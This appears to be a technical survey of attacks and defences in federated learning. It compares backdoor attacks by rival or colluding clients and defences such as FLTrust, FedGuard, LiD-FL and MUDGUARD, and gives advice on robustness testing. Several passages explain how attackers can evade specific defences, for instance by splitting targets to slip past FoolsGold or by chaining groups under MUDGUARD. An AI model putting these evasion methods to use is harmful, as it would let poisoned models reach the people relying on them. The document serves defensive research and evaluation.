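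These certificates require far more than an honest majority of clients. Since every malicious client might be in a different group, 20 groups can certify accuracy against at most ten malicious clients, or 10% of the population. Using more groups raises that limit but leaves fewer clients to train each model. Nakada and colleagues tried between 1 and 100 groups, and 20 worked best. With 50 groups, each model learned only four digits, and certified accuracy, summed over all numbers of attackers, fell by about three quarters. The server also has to run every model on every input.

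In tests with actual backdoors, all malicious clients used the same target class. *CARVY-FL* did better than random grouping against six or eight attackers, but sometimes worse against ten or eleven. For *CARVY-FL*, the researchers placed each attacker in a different group where possible, so ten attackers controlled half the votes. Under random grouping, some attackers shared a group, and ten of them controlled 8.7 groups on average. The tests did not include attackers with different target classes, who would have split their votes.

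The grouping method also weakens the certificate. The proof assumes that a malicious client corrupts only its own group, but in *CARVY-FL* the groups depend on the updates clients send. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate its update to influence which cluster the server puts it in. This might also change which honest clients train together, and so affect several models. FLCert avoids this problem by assigning clients to groups by their ID numbers.

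### Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes

A model usually gives a probability for each class, so a server can average the probabilities instead of counting votes. In *Robust Federated Inference*, Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) study this for clients that keep their own trained models and answer the server's queries. They assume that fewer than half of the answers to any query are malicious, though the malicious clients may differ between queries.

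The server could apply an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule to the probabilities, but a small error can still change the answer. Suppose the honest average gives 50% to "cat", 49% to "dog" and 1% to "fox". An aggregate of 49%, 50% and 1% is 0.014 away from that average but changes the answer to "dog".

A guarantee therefore also needs a clear gap between the two most probable classes. For the trimmed mean, Dhasade and colleagues proved that the answer cannot change if this gap is at least

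$$\frac{2\sigma_x\,\big(\sqrt{f}+\sqrt{n\kappa}\,\big)}{\sqrt{n-f}} ,$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the clients' uncorrupted probabilities for the class on which they disagree most. With 17 clients, four of them malicious, the gap must be 5.6 times $\sigma_x$. Since no gap can exceed 1, the guarantee covers only inputs for which $\sigma_x$ is below about 0.18.

Their experiments give some indication of how much it matters whether attackers aim at the same class. One attack flips the malicious clients' scores. Another pushes the result towards the second most probable class, which is also the worst case in the voting certificate. With four malicious clients among 17, the trimmed mean reached these accuracies:

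| Dataset | Flipped scores | Push to second class, server's rule unknown | Push to second class, server's rule known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 63.3% | 59.4% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 74.8% | 71.5% | 60.8% |
| AG-News (news articles) | 84.3% | 81.4% | 72.6% |

When the attackers did not know the server's rule, aiming at the second class did three to four points more damage than flipping scores. Knowing the rule added another nine to fifteen points. In these tests, the attackers' knowledge of the rule mattered more than their choice of a common target. Each test used one attack at a time, so the results do not show how the trimmed mean handles malicious clients that carry out different attacks on the same query.

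### Why a plurality gives no worst-case guarantee

In the examples with Krum and with 20 voting models, only the attackers' arrangement changed, not their number. A single attacker who controls all six clients can make them all send 5, and one who controls 12 models can give them all the same target. Once half or more of the clients are malicious, the exchange-of-roles argument rules out any guarantee. A report that a rule "tolerates 60% malicious clients" may be accurate for the competing attackers in the test, but it doesn't apply to a single attacker who controls all of those clients.

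An operator may have good reason to expect attackers to be rivals, for example if the clients are competing firms with verified identities. Even then, independent attackers may happen to share an objective. Suppose that each of the 12 corrupted models belongs to a different attacker, who picks one of nine wrong classes at random. The chance that eight or more pick the same class, enough to tie with or beat the eight honest votes, is about one in 15,000. But if one class is so attractive that each attacker picks it with probability one half, the chance is 19%. If the model assesses loan applications, for instance, most attackers would probably want it to answer "approve".

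The assumption that attackers have distinct objectives is therefore about their motives, and it needs evidence beyond proof that the clients belong to different owners.

### Experiments with independent attackers

In their 2024 study of non-cooperative backdoors, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attacker its own trigger and its own target class. The server averaged the updates of ten out of 100 clients in each round, without a robust rule. The attacks began after the model had finished its normal training, and the attackers then took part in every round. The table compares one attacker, averaged over separate runs with eight different triggers, with all eight attackers together:

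| Dataset | Mean attack success, one attacker | Mean attack success, eight attackers | Ordinary accuracy, one attacker | Ordinary accuracy, eight attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.2% | 84.8% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 84.8% | 87.5% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 76.8% | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 94.3% | 0.02% | 52.9% | 38.3% |

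Nguyen and colleagues do not state how many clients in a round were malicious. If all eight attackers took part in every round of ten clients, the experiment did not test eight attackers against an honest majority. Going from one attacker to eight would also have changed two things at once, adding new objectives and reducing the number of honest clients from nine to two.

The nine-point fall on CIFAR-10 may not mean much. With all eight attackers present, one trigger, a tall thin line, worked on only 27% of images, while the other seven averaged 84%. The fall is also small compared with the variation between runs. Single attackers reached between 74% and 91% on CIFAR-10 in the main series, but a single attacker in a separate series reached only 61%. Adding attackers in that separate series raised the mean, which reached 80% with seven.

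The collapse in backdoor accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet is too large to be random variation, and it began while honest clients were still the majority. Two attackers reached 89% and 86%, but with three attackers, one reached 90% and the others only 4% and 2%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model may be too small, or the dataset may have too many classes, for the model to learn several backdoors along with its main task. Honest clients gained little from the attackers' interference with one another, because accuracy on the main task still fell from 52% with one attacker to 38% with eight.

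The two defences in the study gave little protection. Clipping long updates left the mean attack success on CIFAR-10 at 79%. Adding noise lowered it to 56% but also reduced ordinary accuracy from 76% to 42%.

### When one attacker displaces the others

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined such interference in *Infighting in the Dark*, with far fewer attackers per round. Three of 100 clients were malicious, each with a different target class. The server sampled ten clients per round, and attackers took part only when sampled, so a round contained 0.3 malicious clients on average and at most three.

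In the 2025 version of the paper, three attackers using the oldest backdoor method in the comparison had a mean success rate of 32% on CIFAR-10, but one succeeded on about 90% of triggered images and the other two on about 3% each. Li and colleagues explain that the attackers wanted different outputs but their triggers produced similar patterns inside the model, so they competed for the same parameters and the strongest attacker won.

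This interference helps a defender only a little. It removed two backdoors but left one that worked almost every time, and the operator would not know which one remained. Reporting only the mean success rate of 32% would make the system look much safer than it was.

The same attackers fared very differently against different defences:

| Defence | Mean attack success | Gap between the most and least successful attackers | Ordinary accuracy |
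|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 87.7 points | 91.8% |
| FoolsGold | 32.5% | 89.5 points | 88.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 1.6% | 4.6 points | 92.4% |
| FLAME | 1.8% | 5.3 points | 92.6% |

FoolsGold gave no protection, possibly because attackers with distinct objectives do not resemble one another closely enough for it to penalise them. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by three points. Multi-Krum and FLAME stopped all three backdoors, but at least seven of the ten clients in every round were honest. Both defences therefore had the honest majority they need, and their success is not evidence that an honest plurality would have been enough.

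Later attack methods removed the interference, and all three backdoors then worked on about 99% of triggered images when no defence was used. Two of these methods still had average success rates of 78% and 92% against Multi-Krum.

### One adversary with several targets

A single adversary can control attackers with distinct objectives. In a preliminary test in *Act in Collusion*, one adversary had three malicious clients attack a traffic-sign classifier in different rounds, each with its own trigger and target. When a new backdoor became effective, an earlier one often weakened sharply.

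The clients' gradients in the model's last layer had cosine similarities of −0.04, −0.11 and −0.17, so they partly opposed one another. The formula in the section on shared objectives gives three such updates of equal length a combined length of about 1.5 times that of one update, compared with 3 times if they were fully aligned, so the attackers would lose about half their strength by pursuing different objectives.

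When the adversary planned the clients' training together, the backdoors regained most of their lost effectiveness. Each worked on more than 80% of triggered images, whereas with the older methods some had fallen below 50% and others close to zero. An operator therefore cannot assume that backdoors will weaken each other just because an attack has several targets.

An adversary can also have all its clients work on every target. In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025), for example, colluding clients develop triggers for all target classes together. The attack has many targets, but the clients share them all. To decide whether attackers have distinct objectives, an assessor should therefore compare what each client is trying to do rather than count the backdoors in the model.

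### Identical and separate targets compared

The clearest comparison of identical and separate targets comes from federated contrastive learning, where clients use unlabelled images to train an encoder, a model that turns an image into a list of features. Other people can then build classifiers on it. In *BAGEL*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in an encoder so that classifiers built on it would inherit them.

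Three of the ten clients in every attack round were malicious, and there were three targets, each in a different classification task. In one version, all three attackers pursued all three targets. In the other, each attacker pursued one. The number of attackers and the list of targets stayed the same, so only the division of the work changed. The attack success rates were:

| Classification task | Similar client data, identical targets | Similar client data, separate targets | Different client data, identical targets | Different client data, separate targets |
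|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 78.5% | 90.4% | 74.8% | 82.8% |
| Photographs | 93.3% | 96.1% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| Traffic signs | 95.5% | 95.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

The attacks did slightly better in every case when each attacker had a separate target, most of all on house numbers. The attackers did not displace one another as they did in *Infighting in the Dark*. One likely reason is that each target belonged to a different classification task, so the backdoors did not compete to give the same classifier different answers. Each attacker could also concentrate on one target instead of three. Even a clean encoder assigned 31% to 36% of the triggered house numbers to the target class, so not all of the measured success came from the attack.

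The choice of targets had a much larger effect when the server used FoolsGold. In attacks lasting many rounds, the attackers had little success with identical targets, but with separate targets their success rose slowly at first and then reached a high level. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that attackers with identical targets sent similar updates, so FoolsGold reduced their weight, while attackers with separate targets sent different updates and kept their weight. Clipping updates and adding noise did not stop these long attacks, whether the targets were identical or separate.

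Distinct objectives can help Krum and voting, which do worse when attackers agree and form a large group, but they can defeat FoolsGold, which then has no close matches to penalise. A single adversary that knows the server uses FoolsGold therefore has a reason to give its clients separate targets, even if it needed only one.

### More attackers or a different division of work?

Comparisons between one attacker and several usually change both the number of attackers and how they divide the work. The attack in the introduction that splits one trigger among several clients is an example. Its inventors reported that splitting made the backdoor stronger, but they compared four attackers who each used one piece with a single attacker who used the whole trigger.

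In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) separated these two effects in 875 training runs by adding the missing comparison, in which the same four attackers all use the whole trigger. Some further runs used 14 attackers.

Adding attackers while keeping the trigger whole raised the attack success rate in every repetition. The average increase was 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset, the model and when the rate was measured. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally well. Whether dividing helped depended partly on how far apart the pieces were in the image.

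Lian, Zeng and Wang first chose the attackers' training time to suit the whole trigger. On small networks, the divided trigger then did up to 56 points worse than the whole one, but most of this gap disappeared when the attackers trained for longer. An assessor who sees a large difference between two kinds of attacker should therefore check whether the researchers tuned both.

The number of malicious updates matters more than the number of clients that send them. In a repeat of the original experiment, a single attacker who injected the backdoor four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers who injected it once each.

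Dividing the trigger did not help attackers get past the defences either. With four malicious clients among 100 and ten clients per round, the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Defence | Four attackers, whole trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Clipping and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% |

All the attackers in these runs had the same target class, so the results cover ways of dividing a shared objective but not attackers who want different outputs. Research on distinct objectives has the same problem of comparison. The 2024 study with one and eight attackers changed the number of attackers, the number of targets and the share of honest clients together, so disagreement between attackers may not alone explain the collapse on Tiny-ImageNet. *BAGEL* kept the number of attackers fixed, which makes its comparison more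 informative, though it covers only encoders and two kinds of defence.

Lian, Zeng and Wang reviewed nineteen studies of backdoors planted by several clients and found that researchers had rarely compared attackers with several targets to the same attackers sharing one target. Without that comparison, an operator cannot tell how much of a defence's apparent success is due to attackers interfering with one another.

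## Choosing a defence when an honest majority cannot be assumed

If anyone can register clients, an operator may have to plan for rounds in which most updates are malicious. The exchange-of-roles argument then rules out any guarantee, but only if the server has no information beyond the clients' updates and must return a single model. Suppose again that five clients report 0 and five report 10. If the server has a trustworthy measurement of its own, say 1, it can infer that the clients reporting 0 are probably the honest ones. Otherwise, it can return both 0 and 10, one of which will be right.

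Defences against a malicious majority either give the server some clean data, as FLTrust, loss-based clustering and FedGuard do, or produce several models without deciding which is good, as LiD-FL and MUDGUARD do.

### Comparing updates with one computed on clean data

In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small clean dataset, called root data, and trains on it in every round just as a client would. Let $u_0$ be the resulting update. Client $i$ receives the trust score

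$$s_i=\max\big(0,\ \cos(u_i,u_0)\big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. The server then rescales every client's update to the length of $u_0$ and averages them with the scores as weights:

$$R=\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\sum_i s_i}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{u_i}{\lVert u_i\rVert}.$$

FLTrust gives a score of zero to a client that sends the exact opposite of $u_0$, no matter how many other clients send the same update. Attackers gain nothing by sending longer updates, and the server doesn't need to estimate $f$. In 2020 experiments on six datasets, FLTrust used fewer than 100 root examples and faced attackers who tailored their updates to it. With 40% to 60% of clients malicious, its models were as accurate as those trained by plain averaging without an attack.

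The aggregate never points against $u_0$, but it can point mostly in another direction. Suppose that 60 of 100 clients are malicious and that every update, honest or malicious, has a similarity of 0.2 to $u_0$. All clients then carry equal weight, and the aggregate moves along $u_0$ by 0.2 times the length of $u_0$. If the remaining components of the malicious updates all point in one direction, they also move the aggregate 0.59 times that length in that direction. If those components are unrelated, they move it only 0.08 times that length. FLTrust therefore handles distinct objectives more easily than a shared one. A shared objective does the most damage when honest clients' data differ, because honest updates then also have low similarity to $u_0$ and do not outweigh the malicious ones.

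### Keeping the models with the lowest loss

The server can also use its root data to compute the loss of each submitted model, as *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The server then splits the losses into a low group and a high group, using the smallest and largest losses as starting points, and averages the models in the low group. The method needs at least one honest client in each round and an honest server, though a trusted client can take the server's role.

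Their argument covers the simplest version, in which the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. Let $\ell$ be the true loss and $\ell_S$ the loss on the root data, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\delta$ for any model. Then

$$\ell(w_{t+1})\;\le\;\ell_S(w_{t+1})+\delta\;\le\;\underset{\text{honest } i}{\text{average}}\ \ell_S(w^{(i)})+\delta\;\le\;\underset{\text{honest } i}{\text{average}}\ \ell(w^{(i)})+2\delta ,$$

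where $w^{(i)}$ is the model from client $i$. The middle step holds because the lowest loss among all clients can't exceed the honest clients' average. The malicious models drop out of the bound at that point, however many there are.

The error of $2\delta$ can recur in every round. For example, if honest training removes a tenth of the remaining excess loss per round, the excess can settle as high as $20\delta$. Kritharakis and colleagues say that $\delta$ is proportional to $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of root examples, but they do not spell out their assumptions. Sampling errors usually shrink more slowly, as $1/\sqrt M$.

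The full method averages a group of models, so one attacker can get another's model into the average by sending a much worse one. Attackers gain nothing here by sending similar models. Suppose three honest models have losses of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35, and a malicious one has a loss of 1.5. The split isolates the malicious model. If a second attacker sends a model with a loss of 50, that model forms the high group alone, and the server averages the first attacker's model with the honest ones.

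In the 2025 experiments, five of ten clients were malicious and all clients had similar data. The accuracies were:

| Rule | Photographs, reversed labels | Photographs, reversed updates | Digits, reversed labels | Digits, reversed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based clustering | 64.9% | 65.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 65.1% | 65.5% | 49.8% | 98.3% |
| Krum | 60.2% | 59.2% | 48.7% | 97.5% |
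| Coordinate-wise median | 33.2% | 2.3% | 41.3% | 10.0% |

Multi-Krum did as well as the new method except when attackers reversed the labels of digits or, in a further test, of clothing. These attackers worked independently but all reversed the labels in the same way, so this is a rare test of a shared objective without coordination. Kritharakis and colleagues attribute Multi-Krum's failure to the similarity of the malicious updates.

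The server in these tests appears to have had about 5,000 photographs or 4,000 digits as root data, roughly as many as each client. A server with that much data could train a useful model by itself, but the experiments did not include such a model for comparison. An operator with root data should make this comparison, because if the model trained with the defence is no better than the server's own, the clients have added nothing.

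### Testing how a client's model behaves

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed for rounds in which most clients are malicious and use different attacks. The test relies on membership inference, a way to tell whether a model trained on a given example. Models are usually more confident about examples they trained on, and poisoning tends to reduce that confidence.

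The server sends every client the same few clean images, and each client must train on them along with its own data. Before training starts, the server prepares its detector:

1. It trains 100 "shadow" models on the clean images, some honestly and some with known attacks.
2. It picks one honest shadow model as a reference.
3. It measures how far each shadow model's predicted probabilities are from the reference's, once over all classes and once for the correct class alone.
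4. It trains a classifier to separate honest from attacked models using these two numbers.

In each round, the server applies the classifier to the clients' models and averages only those that pass. If none passes, it keeps the one closest to the reference.

Jiang and colleagues ran tests with 30 clients, 27 of them malicious, and seven kinds of attack in the same round. "Ranking by loss" in the table is an older rule that keeps the $n-f$ models that do best on clean data, and the server supplied the correct $f$.

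| Rule | Digits, similar data | Digits, different data | Traffic signs, similar data | Traffic signs, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 98.6% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| FedGuard | 96.2% | 92.9% | 97.8% | 87.3% |
| Ranking by loss | 9.7% | 9.6% | 97.8% | 86.7% |
| FLTrust | 26.2% | 27.4% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 75.7% | 64.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The median reached 76% accuracy on digits with 90% of clients malicious, which shows how much a mixture of attacks can help a defence. Some of the attacks were mild, such as adding a little random noise, and others pushed the model in unrelated directions. If the same number of clients had all sent the same bad update, that update would have been the median.

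FedGuard judges each model separately, so attackers gain no advantage from agreeing or disagreeing with one another. An attack's resemblance to those used to train the detector matters more. For instance, the "Lie" attack in these tests added independent random noise, whereas in Baruch and colleagues' version all attackers sent the same shifted update.

Backdoors are a particular concern because a malicious client also receives the clean images and can learn them as well as an honest client does, while adding a behaviour that those images never trigger. FedGuard rejected the backdoor attackers in a smaller test, but they had poisoned half of their data and were not trying to evade detection. Jiang and colleagues do not report an attack success rate.

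The model's 84.8% accuracy on digits in that smaller test also needs an explanation before an operator relies on it. Seven of the eight clients were malicious and FedGuard accepted none of them in ten rounds, so the model must have learned from one honest client and six or seven shared images. But the researchers describe a data split so uneven that nearly all images of a digit go to one client. The honest client would then have images of only one or two digits, while a model must recognise at least nine to exceed 82% accuracy.

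### How good the clean data must be

Root data must represent the clients' data because a client whose kind of data is missing from the root data looks untrustworthy. Suppose that updates from hospitals treating adults point along $(1,0)$ and updates from children's hospitals along $(0,1)$. If nine tenths of the root data come from adults, the update computed from them, $u_0$, might be $(0.9, 0.1)$. FLTrust then gives a hospital for adults a score of 0.99 and a children's hospital a score of 0.11, so the children's hospital gets a ninth as much weight. With no children in the root data, even an honest children's hospital would get a score of 0.

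For loss-based methods, bias in the root data adds to $\delta$. Collecting more root data reduces the part of $\delta$ that comes from random sampling, but it doesn't remove the bias if the new data come from the same unrepresentative source. Under the three clean-data methods, different clients can also fail for different reasons. For example, a children's hospital's model may have a high loss on adults' records even if it is excellent for children.

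Very small root sets can't represent much. In the tests of FedGuard, the server had clean images equal to 0.01% of each dataset, both for FedGuard and for the methods it was compared with. That meant six or seven images for ten digits and four or five for 43 kinds of traffic sign, so neither set could include every class. FLTrust's poor results there do not contradict its better results from 2020, when it had up to 100 examples and faced fewer attackers. *MUDGUARD*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, reported that in tests from 2022 FLTrust stayed close to attack-free accuracy even with a large malicious majority.

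Poisoned root data can make FLTrust favour attackers. In the simplest case, a mislabelled example contributes the exact opposite of a correct example's gradient, so the root update keeps its direction until half of the examples are mislabelled and reverses after that. FLTrust would then give honest clients a score of zero and put all its weight on attackers. The honest-majority assumption now applies to the root data instead of the clients, which makes it much easier to check, because the operator can inspect a hundred examples by hand. Half is an optimistic limit, however, since a backdoor affects only triggered inputs and a few poisoned examples may be enough to make a backdoored update look acceptable.

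The operator must therefore control where the data come from. Labelling new examples or using a public dataset works for photographs, but public data may differ from what clients hold, and attackers may have contributed to them. Wang and colleagues object that server-held data break the premise of federated learning. This objection holds if the data come from clients, but not if the operator owns them or has permission to use them. For private records such as medical histories or typed messages, suitable root data may not exist.

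### A list of models instead of one

*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) needs no data at the server. It uses list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is good.

The server's list of candidate models must grow as the honest share of clients shrinks. If two of ten clients are honest, the attackers can form four more pairs, each as consistent as the honest pair but with a different best model. The server cannot tell the five pairs apart, so it needs five models to be sure of including the right one. In general, it needs at least $\lfloor 1/h\rfloor$ models, where $h$ is the share of clients that are honest.

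The server in LiD-FL keeps $K$ models and updates the list in each round:

1. It picks one model from the list and one client at random, and the client trains that model further.
2. It adds the result to the list, which now has $K+1$ models, and sends the whole list to every client.
3. Each honest client votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own validation data, while malicious clients vote as they like.
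4. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

A model with more than $1/(K+1)$ of the votes can't come last. If all honest clients vote for the same model, it receives a share $h$ of the votes, which exceeds $1/(K+1)$ whenever $K\ge\lfloor 1/h\rfloor$. For example, with 35 clients, 14 of them honest, and $K=2$, their model gets 14 votes, and 12 are enough to ensure it doesn't come last.

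Progress slows quickly as attackers become more numerous. The best model improves for certain only when the server picks both that model and an honest client, which has probability $h/K$:

| Malicious share | Shortest list | Models each client downloads per round to vote | Rounds that pick the best model and an honest client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 20% |
| 80% | 5 | 6 | 4% |
| 90% | 10 | 11 | 1% |
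| 99% | 100 | 101 | 0.01% |

Liu, Shan and colleagues proved that the best model on the list approaches the honest optimum. The theorem requires honest clients to draw data from the same source, and every example's loss must have curvature between $\mu$ and $L$, with $\mu$ above zero. Neural networks do not meet the second condition. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the gradient noise and $\eta$ the error in clients' estimates of a model's loss. Apart from factors very close to 1, the expected excess loss after $T$ rounds is at most

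$$e^{-\frac{\mu h}{LK}T}\,\big(\ell_{\text{start}}-\ell_{\min}\big)+\frac{K\,(4\eta L+\sigma^2)}{2\mu h}.$$

More rounds shrink only the first term. The second term is proportional to $K/h$, which is 5 when 60% of clients are malicious and 100 when 90% are.

The vote must also work in every round. If a client's loss estimate for a model is accurate with probability $p$, then keeping the chance of a failed vote below $\phi$ per round requires at least

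$$\frac{\ln(1/\phi)}{2x^2}\quad\text{honest clients, where}\quad x=p^{K+1}-\frac{1}{(K+1)h}.$$

The published theorem has $x$ where it should have $x^2$, which makes the requirement too weak because $x$ is below 1. With 60% of clients malicious, $p=0.99$ and 1,500 rounds, 99% confidence requires 318 honest clients, or about 800 clients in total. The experiments had 35 clients, well outside the range the theorem covers.

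With 60% of clients malicious, a neural network for handwritten characters trained with LiD-FL still reached 71% to 73% accuracy under six attacks. Plain averaging, norm bounding and the two medians each fell to 1% or less under at least one of these attacks. Against random noise, however, norm bounding reached 78%, compared with 71% for LiD-FL. A simpler model trained with LiD-FL reached 55% to 57% accuracy with 60% of clients malicious, and 49% to 55% with 80% malicious.

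The server can't choose a model from the final list, so each client tests the models on its own data and uses the one it prefers. This suits hospitals with their own labelled records but not a company that has to install one model on new phones. For the experiments, the researchers reported the model with the highest average test accuracy, which assumes that clients choose correctly. A backdoored model can also have the lowest loss, and then honest clients will vote for it and later choose it. The experiments didn't test this case, since none of the six attacks was a backdoor.

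Distinct attacker objectives may not help LiD-FL. To remove the good model, attackers must give every other model more votes than the honest clients give the good one. If they all support one bad model, the other bad models get no votes and the server removes one of those. Suppose the server keeps two of three models but only 10 of 35 clients are honest, so the list is too short to guarantee keeping a good model. The good model survives if all 25 malicious clients vote for the same bad model, but it is removed if 12 vote for one and 13 for the other. A single attacker can plan that split, and rival attackers may produce it by accident.

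In one test with 60% of clients malicious, attackers who spread their votes lowered accuracy from 72% to 60% under the attack of Baruch and colleagues, though in most tests spreading votes did less harm than concentrating them. If the honest clients agree, counting votes protects a list of the right length whatever the attackers want. If the honest clients' data differ, their votes may split, and Liu, Shan and colleagues leave that case for future work.

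### A separate model for each group

MUDGUARD also avoids deciding who is honest. The server groups clients by the similarity of their updates, averages within each group, and returns each average only to the clients in that group. If the groups separate attackers from honest clients, the attackers corrupt only their own models, however many attackers there are.

To form the groups, Wang and colleagues subtract the mean from each update and describe each client by a list of its similarities to every client, including itself. The DBSCAN algorithm then joins clients whose lists are close and treats isolated clients as outliers. Wang and colleagues recommend a distance limit below $\sqrt2$. Their proof covers attackers who send independent random signs, but not those who send purposeful updates. Each random-sign attacker has a similarity of 1 to itself and about 0 to every other client, so two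 such attackers' lists differ by about 1 in two places and are about $\sqrt2$ apart.

In the 2022 experiments on digits, with 60 of 100 clients malicious, honest clients' models reached 95% to 98% accuracy, compared with 97.7% when the honest clients trained alone. An ordinary backdoor worked on 0.1% of triggered images. With 90% of clients malicious, the honest clients' models were still 94% to 97% accurate. The hardest attack to separate used unusual handwriting with false labels, and its success rate rose from 2% to 9% as the malicious share grew from 60% to 90%.

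With 60% of clients malicious, the grouping was correct for at least 92% of both honest and malicious clients under most attacks on digits, but for only 86% to 88% under the unusual-handwriting attack. Most errors came early in training, when poisoned updates still resembled honest ones.

An honest client grouped with attackers receives the group's average update for that round and applies it to its own model. The bad step stays in its model even if it returns to the honest group in the next round. Wang and colleagues limit the size of that step by using only the sign of each parameter's change, so a malicious step is no larger than an honest one. A client misplaced in 7% of 250 rounds would take about 18 such steps. The attackers can also subtract their own updates from the average to recover the honest client's update, so clients add random noise to protect their data. An honest client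 with very unusual data may be an outlier in every round and lose the benefit of training with others.

A shared objective makes the attackers easier to separate because their updates form a tight group. Wang and colleagues assume that all attackers in a round use the same kind of attack, and leave mixtures as an open problem. Mixtures could be harder because DBSCAN puts clients in the same group if a chain of close neighbours connects them. If honest clients lie at 0 and 0.5, attackers at 3, and the distance limit is 1, the groups stay separate. Two more malicious clients at 1.3 and 2.2 would join all the clients into one group.

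Attackers can also keep their updates close to those of honest clients. The MUDGUARD researchers left out Baruch and colleagues' attack of this kind, reasoning that attackers would need to know honest clients' gradients. But the attackers in that work needed only their own data, so an operator should test MUDGUARD against them.

Like the private version of FLAME, MUDGUARD can form the groups without any server seeing a whole update. It uses more than two servers and requires that fewer than half be malicious. It therefore assumes an honest majority of servers instead of clients, which an operator can arrange by contract. The servers must exchange a lot of data. For a medium-sized image network, they exchanged about 5,200 MB per round when some of them could be malicious, and 35 MB when all followed the protocol.

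### Which way out to take

If the operator has clean data and must deliver one model to everyone, a defence that uses those data is the better option. If each client can use its own model, LiD-FL may work without clean data when honest clients have similar data, and MUDGUARD may do so when honest clients' updates stay closer to one another than to the attackers'. An operator who has no clean data and must deliver one model cannot use any of these methods, and can only restrict who may join until an honest majority is credible again.

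A server that can switch between defences must still choose among them. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) let the server select a defence adaptively, without knowing the attack or the number of attackers. They then designed an attack that lowered accuracy by 8% to 10% more than earlier attacks did. Unless stated otherwise, their tests assumed that all attackers behave alike.

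| Method | What you must have | What you get | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Clean data that resemble all clients' data | One model, which never moves against the server's own update | Biased or poisoned root data; aligned attackers whose updates partly agree with the server's |
| Loss-based clustering | Clean data as above, and at least one honest client in every round | One model, with a bound of $2\delta$ per round if the server keeps only the best submission | Biased or poisoned root data; an extreme model that makes other malicious ones look normal |
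| FedGuard | A few clean examples for every client to train on, and samples of the expected attacks | One model, without a proven bound | Attacks that leave behaviour on the shared examples unchanged, such as a careful backdoor |
| LiD-FL | A known minimum honest share $h$, and honest clients with similar data who can test models | At least $\lfloor 1/h\rfloor$ models, one of them with low loss | Unlimited fake identities; honest clients who disagree; backdoors that do not raise the loss |
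| MUDGUARD | Honest updates that are closer to one another than to malicious ones, and a trusted server or an honest majority of several | One model per group, with no label saying which group is honest | Attackers who stay close to honest clients or link the groups; honest clients with unusual data |

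## Running a robustness test and reporting it

Proofs rarely establish how accurate a defended model will be, so most claims of robustness rest on experiments. Many of those experiments are too easy. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences. About 30% tested only on MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset used in many of the experiments above, and 40% used simple attacks.

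Testing a defence only on digits can hide a serious weakness. In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) trained classifiers with ten clients, three of which shifted their updates slightly, much as in Baruch and colleagues' attack. On MNIST digits, plain averaging, which has no defence, reached 98.7% accuracy, and the coordinate-wise median was 1.4 points lower at 97.3%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, averaging reached 68% and the median was 19 points lower at 49%.

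### Changing one condition at a time

A test can vary five conditions: the number of malicious clients per round, whether they share an objective, whether they coordinate, what they know about the defence, and how heterogeneous the honest clients' data are. Five attacker counts, three levels of heterogeneity and two settings for each of the other three conditions give 120 combinations. Running four attacks five times each on every combination would take 2,400 training runs.

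Testing takes less compute if the tester starts from one demanding baseline and changes one condition at a time, which requires ten settings and 200 runs. A good baseline has $\hat f$ malicious clients in every round, the most the defence has to withstand. These clients share an objective, coordinate and know the defence, and honest clients' data differ as much as in the pilot. If two changes each weaken the defence, the tester should also try them together.

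The tester should keep everything else the same, including the honest clients' data, the length of training and the random seeds. But the tester should retune the attackers' settings each time, because Lian, Zeng and Wang found that unequal tuning can create large false differences.

The tester should first fix the number of malicious clients in each round, then repeat the test with random sampling. In one of Al-Masri's tests, 15 of the 50 clients were malicious, and the server sampled 20 clients each round. The average round had six malicious clients, but by the hypergeometric formula about 6% of rounds had nine or more, which exceeds Krum's limit of eight. Multi-Krum's accuracy averaged 23%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. Unless the tester records how many malicious clients were in each round, they cannot tell whether the rule failed within its limit or beyond it.

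Independent attackers also need a clear definition. *XFED* (2026) distinguishes colluding from non-colluding attackers by whether they share private information. In a test of independent attackers, each may therefore use its own data and the global model, but not another attacker's data or updates. An attack's name does not show whether the attackers collude. For example, Baruch and colleagues' attack is coordinated, but in Al-Masri's version of it each attacker acts alone.

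### Tests that no plan should leave out

| Malicious clients per round | Objective | Coordination | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | Accuracy lost to the defence itself |
| 1 | one | none | Whether the defence needs several similar attackers to notice any |
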